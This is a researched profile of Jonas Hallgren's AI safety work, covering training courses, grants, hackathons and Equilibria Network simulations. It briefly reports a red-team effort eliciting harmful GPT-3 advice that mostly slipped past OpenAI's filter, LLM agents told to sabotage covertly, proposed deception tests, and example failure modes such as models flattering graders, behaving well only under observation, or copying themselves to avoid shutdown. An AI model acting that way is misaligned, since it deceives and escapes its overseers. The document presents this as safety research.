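# Jonas Hallgren's career in AI safety research and community organizing

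## Education, affiliations and entry into AI safety

Jonas Hallgren is a Sweden-based researcher and organizer in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Hallgren's personal website lists affiliations with Uppsala University and Equilibria Network, a non-profit they co-direct. Hallgren describes their subject as how groups of agents, human or artificial, can coordinate better. Earlier, they planned training for newcomers to AI safety, worked at a startup and helped develop software for democratic decision-making.

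Most of this work touches on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Some of it is field-building, meaning the courses, groups, events and funding that bring people into a research field and train them. Career guides such as *AGI safety career advice*, which offers students and people early in their careers advice on alignment research and governance work, serve a similar purpose. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.)

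Most public evidence of Hallgren's career comes from posts and profiles on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a public discussion forum where much early alignment work appears, and the EA Forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Newcomers to alignment often post on these sites long before they publish in a journal, if they ever do, and people who move between small organisations and their own projects leave few staff pages. Grant documents add a little, including records of two awards from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and projects in AI safety.

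A forum post is dated, so it is fairly good evidence of what its author was doing that month. Hallgren's profiles are weaker evidence because Hallgren writes them and can change them at any time without leaving a trace. They show how Hallgren describes a role, but they can't establish when it began, what the daily work involved or whether it was paid.

### Education

Hallgren lists a bachelor's thesis on the website, *Red Teaming Democracy*, a simulation of how democratic institutions hold up under attack, and marks it as published. The entry includes no degree subject, dates or university. Uppsala is the natural guess because it is named at the top of the website, but Hallgren does not explain that affiliation, and a student, graduate or employee could each list it. Hallgren also gave Uppsala as their location in an older EA Forum profile, which is consistent with the guess but does not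 confirm enrolment. Searches turn up no university catalogue entry for the thesis.

The website lists game theory, computational social science and category theory (a branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them) among Hallgren's interests. Someone could develop these interests through several different degrees, so they don't show which subject Hallgren studied. Without dates, it is also unclear whether Hallgren was already at university when they began to post about AI.

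### Early posts and the route in

The earliest dated evidence of Hallgren's interest in alignment is a question they posted on LessWrong on 25 February 2021. They asked whether anyone was seriously trying to build a system to work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), and if not, why nobody had started. CEV is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer about it. Yudkowsky had proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI. In August 2021 Hallgren asked whether a database for moral predictions would be worth making. Neither question attracted much attention.

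Hallgren's interest in AI safety may predate the LessWrong question, which only sets a latest possible starting date. In an undated comment, Hallgren wrote of having "basically been into AI Safety for the last 4 years", but this gives no starting year unless the comment can be dated.

Hallgren's early EA Forum posts tend to be about starting and running projects and events. In December 2021 Hallgren published "Field-specific LE (Longterm Entrepreneurship)", followed eight days later by four posts in one evening. One was about accessible projects, and three shorter ones were about EA infrastructure, hosting a small conference or talk, and running a day devoted to a single organisation. A post from February 2022 is more useful than these titles for understanding Hallgren's motive.

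In "EA Job Testing", Hallgren wrote that they were not an AI safety researcher, "just a budding one", though they had been talking to some machine-learning researchers. They had spent three months thinking about a course to let people try a line of work before committing to it, and were already working on a version for AI safety. Training For Good, an organisation with a five-week course on policy careers in Europe, had given some help with that version. Otherwise, Hallgren had worked mostly alone.

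Hallgren based the case for the course on a statistic from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, which had reported a correlation of 0.54 between people's results on work tests and their later performance, the highest of any predictor on its list. Hallgren thought career advisers were neglecting this, and suggested adding job testing to 80,000 Hours' eight-week course. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in performance (0.54 squared), and later in the post Hallgren cited the same figure as a reason for employers not to rely on the results. The two uses of the figure are compatible, because a noisy test can still help someone who is choosing between fields and has almost no other evidence.

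Hallgren sketched a programme of about four weeks:

- Participants would begin by guessing how the hours in a job divide between different kinds of work, and rating how much they would enjoy each kind. They would then see what an actual day looks like and revise their answers.
- Next they would attempt some of the work. For AI safety this included reading research papers and brainstorming ideas, with the reading adjusted to how much machine learning each person knew.
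- The third week would cover whatever the main tasks had missed, such as working in a team, and the last would end in reflection and a long question-and-answer session.

Hallgren wanted experienced people to lead the groups with considerable freedom, which would make the course expensive. They therefore proposed filtering applicants. Because the most enthusiastic applicants might enter the field anyway and so gain least from a test, they suggested selecting people who were uncertain. They also worried that if employers used the course to scout for talent, participants would perform for the employers and the exercise would no longer measure anything, so on balance they preferred to run it for the participants' benefit. One commenter liked the idea but would not have signed up, because several weeks of what amounted to homework seemed too much to ask without a big payoff at the end.

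The post is a plan, and none of Hallgren's later EA Forum titles mentions the programme, so it may never have run. But the post shows that Hallgren was designing AI safety training before they would call themselves an AI safety researcher.

Hallgren's posts became more technical over the next year and a half. In July 2022 they asked on LessWrong whether "agent foundations", the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it reasons, covers all future machine-learning systems. A month later they announced a training programme in distillation, meaning writing that explains or reinterprets existing research. By February 2023 they were posting their own arguments about why AI systems might seek power. In an undated EA Forum comment, Hallgren also urged readers to engage with existing alignment research before working independently, and invited anyone who wanted to start to book a call.

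Hallgren came closest to explaining these choices in "Advice for new alignment people: Info Max", published on 30 May 2023. They had concluded that AI safety was the most important thing they could work on, but doubted that technical research was the best way for them to contribute. They asked Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company, what to do, and Leahy advised them to go to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a tech company. By Hallgren's account, Leahy reasoned that AI development would pass through a few pivotal moments, when projects would need leaders who were both competent and trustworthy.

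Hallgren accepted the aim, but thought the ordinary way to become trusted, ten years of good research, was too slow because they expected powerful AI soon. So they set out to gain skills and experience as fast as possible, which they called "info maxing". In practice this meant starting organisations and projects, most of which they expected to fail. They were also developing a research agenda on how to define the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, hoping to predict when a neural network would behave like an agent. They said they had had the info maxing strategy in mind for nine months, which puts its start at roughly the end of August 2022.

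The strategy would explain why Hallgren's projects around this time were so scattered. But it comes from an advice post for people in a similar position, and such posts tend to make a career look more deliberate than it felt. The December 2021 posts and the job-testing plan also came before the strategy, so it was not the source of Hallgren's interest in starting projects. Neither first-person post explains how Hallgren first came across AI safety.

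### A startup and a digital-democracy project

Hallgren later worked at a company, and in one version of their EA Forum profile they describe themselves as "CSO of a startup" that aims to bring safe collective systems of AIs into the real world. They do not name the startup or spell out "CSO", which could stand for chief scientific officer or chief strategy officer. They call the field "Collective Intelligence Safety or Applied Cooperative AI". Collective intelligence is the ability of people, AI systems or both to solve problems together, and cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work with each other and with people.

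In a comment on the culture of effective altruism, Hallgren described the "bad vibes" of trying hard to get into an EA organisation, and wrote that they were doing for-profit entrepreneurship for AI safety "as a consequence". They enjoyed it and thought it had more impact. Leahy's advice may also have played a part.

According to another comment, Hallgren had spent six months on an algorithm that would use AI to improve an organisation's "interpretability and epistemics", meaning roughly how easy its reasoning is to see and how good its conclusions are. Finding users was difficult. One option was to sell the system to senior executives as a way of keeping the managers below them aligned, but the people they approached were not very excited. The startup instead chose to run the system entirely on AI agents, to show that it made them easier to interpret. Meanwhile, a non-profit that Hallgren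 was helping built an open-source version for other non-profits.

So the startup and the non-profit were separate organisations working on closely related ideas. The non-profit is very probably The Association for Digital Democracy, which develops an open-source decision-making platform called Flowback. *Flowback*, a project description published by the European funding programme TrustChain, lists Hallgren as "AI-safety expert and developer" in a team of four, with Samuel Färdow Kazen as project manager, Loke Hagberg as technical and research lead and Yuliya Hagberg as frontend developer.

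Flowback's central idea is Predictive Liquid Democracy. In a liquid democracy, members can vote on an issue themselves or hand their vote to a delegate, and they can choose different delegates for different subjects. Flowback adds prediction markets, in which participants forecast what a proposal would lead to if it passed. Members propose solutions, evaluate the likely consequences and vote. After carrying out a decision, the group can compare the forecasts with what happened. Hallgren called the method "futarchy with some twists" in an EA Forum comment. Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people should vote on goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them.

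TrustChain credits the algorithm to Loke Hagberg. Hallgren helped redevelop it "to fit an AI implementation". This is the only affiliation from these years with a source other than Hallgren's own writing, though that source may not be fully independent, because funders usually take team biographies from the teams themselves. Hallgren said in an undated comment that they had been working on the platform with a couple of people in Sweden for two years. It is unclear whether this was a job or volunteer work.

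### From "CSO" to co-director

GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors both forums, has two undated copies of Hallgren's EA Forum profile with different job titles. One lists Hallgren as the startup's CSO and the other as co-director of Equilibria Network. Hallgren could have held both jobs at once, but the lists of forum posts point to a simpler explanation.

The newest post on the copy that lists Hallgren as CSO dates from 8 October 2024. The copy that lists Hallgren as co-director has two later posts, "A Phylogeny of Agents" from 15 August 2025 and an essay on cancer and optimization from 7 November 2025. If the CSO copy included every post published by the time it was made, it dates from between October 2024 and August 2025, so the CSO title is almost certainly the older of the two. But Hallgren could have written that description well before October 2024, and could have left it up after the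 job ended.

Hallgren's LessWrong profile, in a copy whose latest post dates from 10 January 2025, has the description "AI Safety person currently working on multi-agent coordination problems" and lists no employer. A multi-agent system is several AI systems, or AI systems and people, that act and affect one another, so the description would fit the startup and Equilibria Network equally well.

Equilibria Network describes itself as a non-profit research organisation that studies "the foundations of collective intelligence as it relates to AI". Its subject overlaps with the startup's, but the two should be treated as separate employers because Hallgren called the startup for-profit and nothing in Hallgren's profiles connects them. One could still have grown out of the other. The profiles also leave out when Hallgren became co-director and who shares the post.

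## Grants, courses and groups for new researchers

In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Hallgren two grants to help other people get into alignment research. In June it approved $14,600 for three months' work on a course that would teach newcomers to AI safety theory how to distil papers. In October it approved $10,000 for four months' work setting up AI safety groups to cover three Swedish universities, "with eventual retreat". Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list both grants in *April 2023*, the fund's account of its grants from January 2022 to April 2023.

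If Hallgren spent all of each grant on living costs, he had about $4,900 a month for the course and $2,500 a month for the groups. The grants were small compared with the fund's average of roughly $37,000 in the period. They weren't especially rare, since the fund accepted half of the applications that it did not reject at first glance. The managers raised their standard at the end of 2022 and estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year, but they did not say which.

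Bergal and colleagues explained their reasoning at length for about fifteen grants, but gave Hallgren's two only one line each. Those lines show what the fund agreed to support, but not what Hallgren then did. That information is only on the forums, which have a good deal about the course and almost nothing about the groups.

### The distillation practicum

In spring 2022, alignment researcher John Wentworth published "A Call for Distillers" on LessWrong, asking for more people to explain difficult alignment work. Hallgren and some collaborators started working on a distillation course at about that time, probably two or three months before the fund approved the stipend. On 18 August, *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (Hallgren and McDougall, 2022) invited applications for a trial run starting in the week of 16 September.

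They called it a practicum because they saw it as closer to a study circle than a course. It would last six weeks, with three or four fellows and a facilitator in each cohort. They wanted three to five cohorts, or 9 to 20 fellows in total. Applicants needed to have finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course, or have equivalent knowledge.

Fellows would spend the first two weeks forming a hypothesis about what makes a distillation useful. In week one they would discuss what distillation contributes to the field. In week two they would study how successful researchers write and analyse what made foundational papers from several technical fields compelling. Each fellow would then choose something to distil and test the hypothesis on it. They would spend week three understanding the material, including how to review a literature and break down a complex concept. They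 would aim for a rough but usable version by the end of week four and a full post by the end of week five. In the last week they would revise their ideas about distillation based on how it had gone, and consider whether to do such work for a living.

Hallgren and McDougall described this loop as essentially the scientific method. That seems a little generous, because a fellow who writes one distillation in six weeks goes through the loop only once. An applicant on the EA Forum had a similar worry, finding the opening too theoretical and suggesting that fellows write something short in week one, get feedback and refine it. Hallgren and McDougall had invited readers to "roast the living crap" out of the exercises, but it is unclear whether they changed the schedule.

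Callum McDougall co-led the practicum, and Hallgren wrote that it would not have become something tangible without McDougall. Jamie Bernardi had supported the idea from early on, and Kay Kozaronek, Rudolf Laine and Oliver Zhang reviewed the curriculum. Wentworth's help may have mattered most, because he told the organisers to rebuild the practicum from scratch, so the version they announced was at least their second. Hallgren had described themselves in February as only a budding researcher, but had found well-placed advisers. Zhang, for example, had received an LTFF grant that month to run a mentorship programme in alignment theory.

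A LessWrong commenter raised a more basic problem, that the announcement did not make clear what it meant by distillation. From Wentworth's post, they had understood the term to mean presenting ideas from a single work or person more clearly or concisely. The draft curriculum covered much more. It included "bushwhackers", who work through a confusing idea, "propagators", who bring ideas to a wider audience, and "Rosetta scribes", who translate between fields, such as interpretability research and chaos theory. Under "field mapping", fellows might chart possible timelines to AGI and argue for some branches over others. The commenter could not see how this differed from doing original conceptual research and writing it up well. If it didn't, they thought, the word had become "hopelessly stretched". They asked for a definition, with examples of what would and would not count.

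Hallgren conceded that the framework was provisional and expressed little confidence in its details. They proposed that a distillation is any work that "takes existing research and reinterprets it in a new light", and that the classic kind mixes propagating and bushwhacking. They also defended the new jargon, arguing that "distillation" was already vague, whereas saying that one is bushwhacking a post tells readers what sort of help to expect.

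The commenter had the stronger argument. Most research papers reinterpret earlier research, so Hallgren's definition excludes very little, and Hallgren gave no example of anything it would exclude. Some of the curriculum's own exercises also fit the definition poorly, since a new argument about AGI timelines need not reinterpret anyone's work. But the labels could still be useful in a workshop, because a facilitator can tell a fellow that a piece is good bushwhacking and poor propagating without knowing exactly where distillation ends.

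It is unknown whether the trial run went ahead. Hallgren's lists of posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong contain no report of results. One EA Forum user, who had studied chemistry and wanted to try distilling, wrote that Hallgren had shared the practicum with them and that it answered all their questions, though this is not evidence that any cohort met.

The closest thing to a follow-up was *The Benefits of Distillation in Research*, in March 2023. In it, Hallgren (2023) argued that good explanations speed up a whole field, because without them each newcomer spends the same time struggling through the same confusing material. Hallgren compared distillers to the people who built Rome's roads, without whom the army would have had fewer recruits and moved more slowly. This is a reasonable case for distillation in general, but it doesn't show that a six-week practicum can produce good distillers,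 which an organizer would want to know before running another.

### Two hackathons and the Swedish groups

Hallgren had meanwhile helped organise two hackathons. The first took place in Stockholm in mid-May 2022 and had little to do with AI. Effective altruism groups at Uppsala University, the Stockholm School of Economics and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran it with EA Sweden for students new to the movement. Ten teams, with 32 people in total, spent a day developing project ideas in global health, animal welfare, nuclear safety or future pandemics. The winning team received 25,000 Swedish kronor, then about €2,400, to put into its idea or another effective project.

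Hallgren co-authored the July write-up with rpraas, Vilhelm Skoglund and Jesper Magnusson, according to the EA Forum's *Hackathons* page. They wrote that they had planned too casually, chosen a weekend when students were busy with exams, and spent perhaps 15% of their time on marketing when 25% would have been better. Only about 45% of the people who signed up came. Attendees rated their enjoyment at 8 or 9 out of 10 on average, but the organisers noticed that people could love the event without being inclined to join a local group, which had been the main purpose. The four did not specify who did what, so Hallgren's share of the work is unclear.

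The second hackathon was about AI safety. In *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, Kran and Hallgren (2022) invited people to spend a weekend, starting on 30 September, studying language models roughly as a cognitive psychologist studies people, by giving them tasks and seeing where they fail. "Black box" means that the investigator looks only at the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. Teams of two to six would meet online and finish with a presentation of under five minutes. Esben Kran and Hallgren also hoped to learn whether hackathons yield real research and give participants experience, and whether they could bring people into alignment on a larger scale. Kran posted the announcement on the EA Forum, but LessWrong's *Apart Research* page, which collects posts connected with that AI safety lab, lists it under both names.

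*Results from the language model hackathon* (Kran, October 2022) describes seven projects by 15 participants over 44 hours. One team wrote 123 prompts designed to get harmful advice out of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The team judged 115 of the answers dangerous, but OpenAI's warning system flagged only 22. Another team raised the model's accuracy on one task from 35% to 81% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A commenter liked this result but wanted more experiments before calling it surprising, such as adding a random phrase instead to see whether any interruption would help.

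Kran also reported that participants' probability of working in alignment rose by 12.5% on average. He did not explain how he had measured this, or whether he meant percentage points. The figure comes from 15 people questioned around an exciting weekend, so it reflects their mood more than their careers. Kran thanked Hallgren and four others for "making it all possible". The others had very different roles. Ian McKenzie gave the opening talk, for example, and Sabrina Zaki entered one of the projects, so the thanks confirm that Hallgren helped but don't show how.

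The October grant for Swedish groups followed within weeks. The fund's summary mentions "2 groups covering 3 universities" but names neither the groups nor the universities. The three universities behind the Stockholm hackathon are an obvious guess, because Hallgren already knew the student organisers there and gave their location as Uppsala. Gothenburg is also possible. In *AI Safety courses*, AI Safety Gothenburg advertised spring courses in governance and alignment for a week running from 26 February to 3 March. Those dates span seven days only in a leap year, which suggests 2024. More than 20 groups around the world were hosting the same courses. The advertisement does not mention Hallgren, and a group active in 2024 may not have started with a 2022 grant.

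Hallgren does not appear to have published anything about the groups, and no account of the retreat has surfaced. Student groups often leave few records beyond a mailing list, so the lack of published accounts is weak evidence that the plan failed. Without such accounts, outsiders cannot tell how many people the groups reached or whether any of them went on to work in AI safety.

### The Alignment Mapping Program

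Hallgren's best-documented training project was a later eight-week course, which Ånestrand, Hallgren and Utilop (2025) looked back on in *The Alignment Mapping Program*. (Utilop is a LessWrong username.) They date the course to 2023 and piloted it in 2024. It was meant for people who had finished an introductory course but were not yet ready for a programme such as MATS, which pairs promising researchers with established mentors. They complained that introductory courses teach the existing approaches to alignment and stop there. They argued that newcomers to a field without an agreed method also need practice in working out the problem for themselves.

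Participants spent the first three weeks making their own maps. In week one they listed every risk from misaligned AI that they could think of, then sorted the list into categories and subproblems on a digital whiteboard. Suppose a participant wrote that a model might learn to flatter the people who grade it, that it might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and that it might copy itself elsewhere so that nobody can switch it off. The first two could share a category, because in both cases people can't tell what the model has learned from how it behaves under observation. The third could go in a category about models gaining power. The participant would then look for gaps, split any category that had become too broad, and sort again until the map ran from the whole problem down to particular failures.

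In week two, participants chose the subproblems that seemed most critical and planned solutions. The person in the example might propose training a second model to check the first. They would then apply "Murphyjitsu", which means imagining that the plan has failed and asking what most likely caused the failure. The cause might be that both models learned from the same data and share blind spots, in which case the plan would need changing. In week three, participants considered where their own strengths and interests best matched the map.

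They turned to established researchers such as Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Victoria Krakovna only after this. From week four to week seven, participants built what the course called "shoulder mentors", simplified models of how each researcher thinks, and used them to challenge their own maps. For example, someone studying Christiano would ask what his ideas about training AI systems in repeated stages implied for their own plan. In week eight, participants chose a direction and wrote a plan with specific projects and goals.

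Ånestrand and colleagues ran five cohorts with about 25 participants in total, four of them online and one in person in Gothenburg. Participants liked the mapping weeks, but about 30% dropped out after week three. Three of the five survey respondents thought the programme should be a core recommended part of every AI safety researcher's path.

With only five answers, three in favor is compatible with true support anywhere between about 15% and 95%, even if the five were a random sample of everyone who might take the course. They probably weren't, since people who drop out of a course are less likely to fill in its survey. The question, whether others should take the course, measured enthusiasm. Testing whether mapping produces more independent researchers would require comparing the participants' later work with that of similar people who had spent the eight weeks on something else, and the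 pilot had no such comparison group.

The survey and the departures are more useful as a guide to what to fix. One participant wanted to study two researchers instead of four in weeks four to seven. Another pointed out that newcomers' beliefs are "raw" and likely to change, so they shouldn't keep building on the first problem and solution they come up with. The second criticism is more serious because it applies to the order of the whole course. People who draw their maps before they know much may spend the following weeks defending bad ones.

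The organisers planned to rebuild weeks four to seven with fewer researchers, have the whole group study one researcher a week, or turn towards projects. After complaints that there was too much reading, they would cut it to two or three hours a week. They would also write clearer instructions with worked examples, and were considering a workshop and a five-week version. The dropout rate may not have been as bad as they feared. If nobody left the mapping pilot before week three, around 70% stayed to the end, compared with the 63% completion rate that Evander H., gergo and ENAIS (2025) reported in *AI Safety Collab 2025* for recent courses they had run.

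That comparison is close because AI Safety Collab's "Program Development Group" created the mapping curriculum. AI Safety Collab helps local groups run courses by sharing the administration and promotion. Its co-founders include Jonathan Salter, who has directed Effective Altruism Stockholm since 2019, according to Chalmers' seminar notice *AI Ethics* (2025). Hallgren's position in the organisation, if any, is unclear. They co-wrote the retrospective, but it doesn't specify who designed the exercises or led the cohorts.

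Ånestrand and colleagues hoped to run the programme again if enough people were interested, but there is no sign that they did. Three days before their retrospective appeared in January 2025, Evander H. and colleagues offered local groups a choice of three other curricula for the spring. *AI Safety Collab 2025 local organizer sign-ups open* lists the final options as a technical track and a policy track, both from outside organisations. For early 2026 the organisers shortened the course to four weeks of discussion using one of those curricula, according to *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*. An undated version of AI Safety Collab's page advertises the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a nine-week programme about making the future go well if humanity survives. The organisers counted more than 1,000 participants across 11 earlier courses, so the mapping pilot was a very small part of their work.

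Hallgren has continued to train people in some form, although their website, which concentrates on the later research into collective intelligence, lists no courses or student groups. In an undated EA Forum comment, they described sorting the mentees in "our latest research program", which they did not name, into character classes from Dungeons & Dragons, such as wizard for an organised researcher with deep knowledge and paladin for a leader who also does operational work. Each mentee also had a level from one to ten, with five for someone with a PhD and some initial knowledge of AI safety. Hallgren thought the game made it easier to talk about people's abilities without taking the numbers too seriously.

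## Research on collective intelligence at Equilibria Network

At Equilibria Network, Hallgren studies what happens when many people and AI systems act together. The organization hopes that methods from complex systems research can partly solve problems such as "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over social functions. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, so testing systems one at a time might not reveal it.

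Very little about the organisation is public. No founding date, staff list, funder or other director's name has surfaced. The network existed by August 2025, when Hallgren advertised a workshop and a research programme there. The two LTFF grants from 2022 were for other projects, so they don't show that the fund has supported the network.

Aaron Halpern is the only research collaborator who appears more than once. In spring 2025 he and Hallgren mentored the project "Value Alignment in Collective Intelligence Systems" for SPAR, a three-month programme that pairs early researchers with mentors. SPAR's *Demo Day* (2025) lists 24 mentees on the project but does not describe its results. It was the largest team that season, when most had five or fewer mentees. Equilibria Network also thanked Halpern for comments on the democracy experiment described below, but it is unclear whether he works there.

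An undated EA Forum comment may explain the size of the team. Hallgren wrote that only about one in 10 or 20 people who already understood related areas "really get" their part of cooperative AI. They couldn't tell in advance who would, so they preferred to give time to anyone who wanted to try. By Hallgren's estimate, a group of 24 would include one or two such people.

### Simulating democracy under attack

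Hallgren's bachelor's thesis is titled *Red Teaming Democracy: An LLM Simulation of Institutional Resilience Under Adversarial Pressure*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The participants in the simulation were LLM agents, large language models set up to make decisions and act. No copy of the thesis has been found, so its detailed design, results, date and supervisor are unknown. But Equilibria Network has published a preliminary account of an experiment that closely matches the title.

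In the experiment, ten LLM agents managed a shared pool of resources over 30 rounds. The researchers told some to increase the pool and others to shrink it while appearing to make reasonable choices. They varied the share of saboteurs from 0% to 90% and compared three systems:

- In direct democracy, every agent votes on how to invest the resources.
- In representative democracy, the agents elect a few of their number to decide.
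- In liquid democracy, agents can hand their votes to others who have performed well.

All three systems included a prediction market. The liquid version has the same name as Flowback's method, Predictive Liquid Democracy, so the experiment compared Flowback's central idea with two more familiar alternatives.

*CI Lab* (Hallgren, 2026), a draft about simulation software, describes the steps in a round for the same three systems. First, a prediction market gives each agent a signal about which investments will do well. Each agent then decides what to support. In liquid democracy, the agents also choose delegates, and the software passes their voting power along. The software then adds up the votes, applies the gain or loss to the shared pool and starts the next round with what is left.

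If three of the ten agents are saboteurs who favour a bad investment and a simple majority decides, direct democracy rejects it by seven votes to three when all the loyal agents vote against it. But the market signals are noisy, and if they mislead three of the loyal agents, the bad investment wins by six to four. In representative democracy, the saboteurs have to be elected before they can vote on investments. In liquid democracy, a saboteur who has collected four other votes casts five. If bad investments lost the group 5% of its pool in every round, it would have only about 21% left after 30 rounds.

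The researchers found that decision-making broke down only when saboteurs were very numerous. However, many saboteurs drifted back towards cooperation as the rounds went on, despite their instructions. A run that began with five saboteurs might have had only two by the end, so the group could have done well because the attack was weak rather than because its voting system was good. Real attackers who want an institution to fail do not tend to start helping it. The researchers acknowledged that without better ways of getting agents to attack, such tests might consistently underestimate coordinated threats.

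The drift may also have affected the comparison between the three systems. Liquid democracy is vulnerable to an attacker who votes sensibly for 20 rounds, collects delegated votes and then uses them all at once. An LLM agent that drifts into cooperation may collect the votes but never use them to attack. Replacing some saboteurs with a simple program that always votes for the worst option could help show whether a system is strong or the attack was weak. The program would not drift into cooperation, though it would be easier to spot than a clever saboteur.

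Even a perfect version of the experiment would reveal only part of what the network wants to know. At 90%, only one of the ten agents is loyal, and a democracy that carries out the wishes of the other nine is arguably working as designed. Gradual disempowerment also doesn't require sabotage. If AI systems made every decision competently and people had no say, the shared pool would grow, which is success by the simulation's measure. To study disempowerment directly, the researchers would need to measure who influenced each decision, as well as how well the group did.

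The researchers described the experiment as a working demonstration of a broader kind of safety test. Most tests of multi-agent systems set agents against one another. The network also wants to test "processes", mechanisms that push a group towards some outcome regardless of who fills the roles. For example, peer review should filter out bad research whether the reviewers work at a famous laboratory or a community college. In one proposed test, some agents would fabricate citations and coordinate their reviews while others checked for manipulation, and the researchers would measure how many false conclusions were accepted. They warned that agents trained to coordinate deception could be dangerous outside the test, and wanted to work with cybersecurity experts to contain them.

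The experiment and the thesis are probably parts of one project. They share a subject and a method, and the network said it was preparing a paper with the full experimental protocols, which could be the thesis. But neither Hallgren nor the network appears to have said so, and Hallgren's part in the experiment is unconfirmed. Hallgren's list of EA Forum posts, which runs to November 2025, doesn't include the account of the experiment. That is weak evidence against Hallgren's involvement, because the list also omits the two hackathon posts that Hallgren co-wrote and someone else published. The account's exact date is also unconfirmed, but the researchers cited work from a 2025 conference as recent, so they wrote it in 2025 or later.

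### CI Lab

Hallgren's website includes two drafts dated 27 February 2026. Hallgren warns that they were written with LLM assistance and are "systematically overconfident", and asks readers to be sceptical of the claims and citations. The warning is deserved, but *CI Lab*, the more practical draft, contains a good idea.

CI Lab is a framework for building simulations of groups from reusable steps. It represents a group as a graph, with agents as points and their relationships as lines between them. Each step takes the current graph and returns a new one, leaving the original unchanged. To turn direct democracy into liquid democracy, a researcher adds the two delegation steps and changes a setting for how votes count. The market and investment steps stay the same, so the researcher can be fairly sure that the voting system caused any difference in the results. New hybrids are also easy to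 build.

Hallgren separates the definition of each step of a simulation from the way a computer runs it. In principle, a researcher could test a simulation on a laptop and then run the same definitions across many machines. Hallgren proposes simulating millions of agents this way and using JAX, a numerical computing library, to speed up the calculations.

The draft includes code outlines but no measurements of speed, cost or accuracy, and there are reasons to doubt the larger figures. If each agent calls a language model once per round, a 30-round simulation needs 300 calls for ten agents and 30 million for a million agents. The network's researchers had already noted that simulations with hundreds of agents get expensive quickly. Hallgren's example code calls GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so JAX can speed up the vote counting but not the model's responses.

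The same language model calls make it harder to deliver the reproducible results Hallgren promises. That promise depends on steps that always turn the same input into the same output, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Researchers could save the answers and replay them to repeat a past run, though they still couldn't predict the results of a new one.

The mathematics also contains a mistake. Hallgren wants the software to guarantee properties such as the conservation of voting power, so that delegation moves votes around without creating or destroying any. A step preserves a property if the property still holds afterwards whenever it held before. Hallgren states that two steps in sequence preserve exactly the properties that both preserve separately, but "exactly" should be "at least", because the sequence can preserve other properties too. For example,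 if ten agents have ten votes, doubling every vote breaks the rule that the total is ten, and so does halving every vote, but doing one after the other leaves the total at ten. The guarantee still holds with this correction, but a program that relied on the original statement would reject some sequences that preserve the required properties.

Hallgren's main reported finding from the democracy study is that a "bounded rationality cushion" makes democracies more resilient. The phrase seems to mean that agents with limited reasoning soften the effect of an attack, but it appears only in the conclusion, without a definition or data. If this is the study that the network described earlier, the cushion could simply be another name for the saboteurs' drift towards cooperation.

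The draft also seems to have had little proofreading. A passage about fungi mentions "CI Labl networks", which is what "mycelial networks" would become if someone replaced "Mycelia" with "CI Lab" throughout the file. The software may therefore have once been called Mycelia.

### Looking for a common mathematics

Hallgren writes on the website that they assume someone in a different field has already solved their problem. They developed this idea in *A Phylogeny of Agents*, the August 2025 post that advertised the network's workshop and research programme. An economist might describe an ant colony as a market with scent trails acting as prices, a biologist as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist as a system that processes information. Hallgren proposed tracing how each field arrived at its way of describing agents, as biologists trace the ancestry of species, to learn which descriptions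 can safely be combined.

Hallgren illustrates why this matters for AI alignment with the example of a company run entirely by AI systems. An economist might find that the company obeys the law and allocates resources efficiently, but miss that it is contributing to a dangerous race with its competitors, which a researcher in cooperative AI would see.

One reader objected that the ants behave the same way whatever an observer imagines. Nobody in the colony pays anyone, so the "prices" exist only in the economist's mind. The reader thought such descriptions might suggest useful questions but are neither true nor false. Hallgren replied that the descriptions had survived because they help people make predictions. This is a reasonable answer, but it needs an example. Hallgren wrote that economic models accurately predict how ants forage, without citing one or showing that such a model does better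 than a biologist's. The example of the AI company is more convincing, because the two observers are checking for different problems and can both be right.

In the second February 2026 draft, Hallgren looks for mathematics that the different fields could share. The original Langlands program is a set of conjectures connecting number theory with harmonic analysis, two distant parts of mathematics. Hallgren (2026), in *Towards a Langlands Program for Collective Intelligence*, proposes similar connections between four ways of studying groups, using shared resources such as fisheries to compare them:

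- Game theory treats each boat as weighing today's catch against future ones.
- Social physics applies methods from statistical physics, and looks for the point at which a small increase in fishing makes the stock collapse.
- Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, concerns what each crew believes about the stock and how it acts to avoid surprises.
- Computational social science simulates how the crews might develop rules and enforce them.

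Hallgren proposes describing all four approaches with a graph of who affects whom, a record of who can observe what, and a set of rules for how participants update their beliefs and choose actions. This is plausible, and a shared notation would help researchers compare models. But graphs can describe almost anything, so being able to describe all four approaches this way doesn't show that they share the same underlying mathematics.

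The more ambitious proposal is that the structure of any group determines how it changes, through the equation ds/dt = −∇F(s). The variable s is the state of the group, and F is its "free energy", roughly a measure of how badly the group's expectations fit what happens. The equation means the group's state always changes in the direction that reduces F fastest, like a ball rolling downhill through thick mud.

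Taken literally, this can't be true of every group. Many groups return to earlier states, which a ball that only rolls downhill can't do. In a standard evolutionary model of rock-paper-scissors, a population with too many rock players gradually fills with paper players, then scissors, then rock again, indefinitely. A more general equation could include a sideways push to allow for these cycles, but then reducing free energy would no longer explain all of the group's behaviour.

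Hallgren also offers three conjectures. One is that the equilibria of game theory, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, may be the same structures as attractors, the states in which a changing system settles. Hallgren points to potential games, in which everyone's incentives follow a single function and the correspondence holds. Rock-paper-scissors is again a problem. Its equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but the population in the evolutionary model circles that point without settling on it, so the conjecture can hold only under certain conditions.

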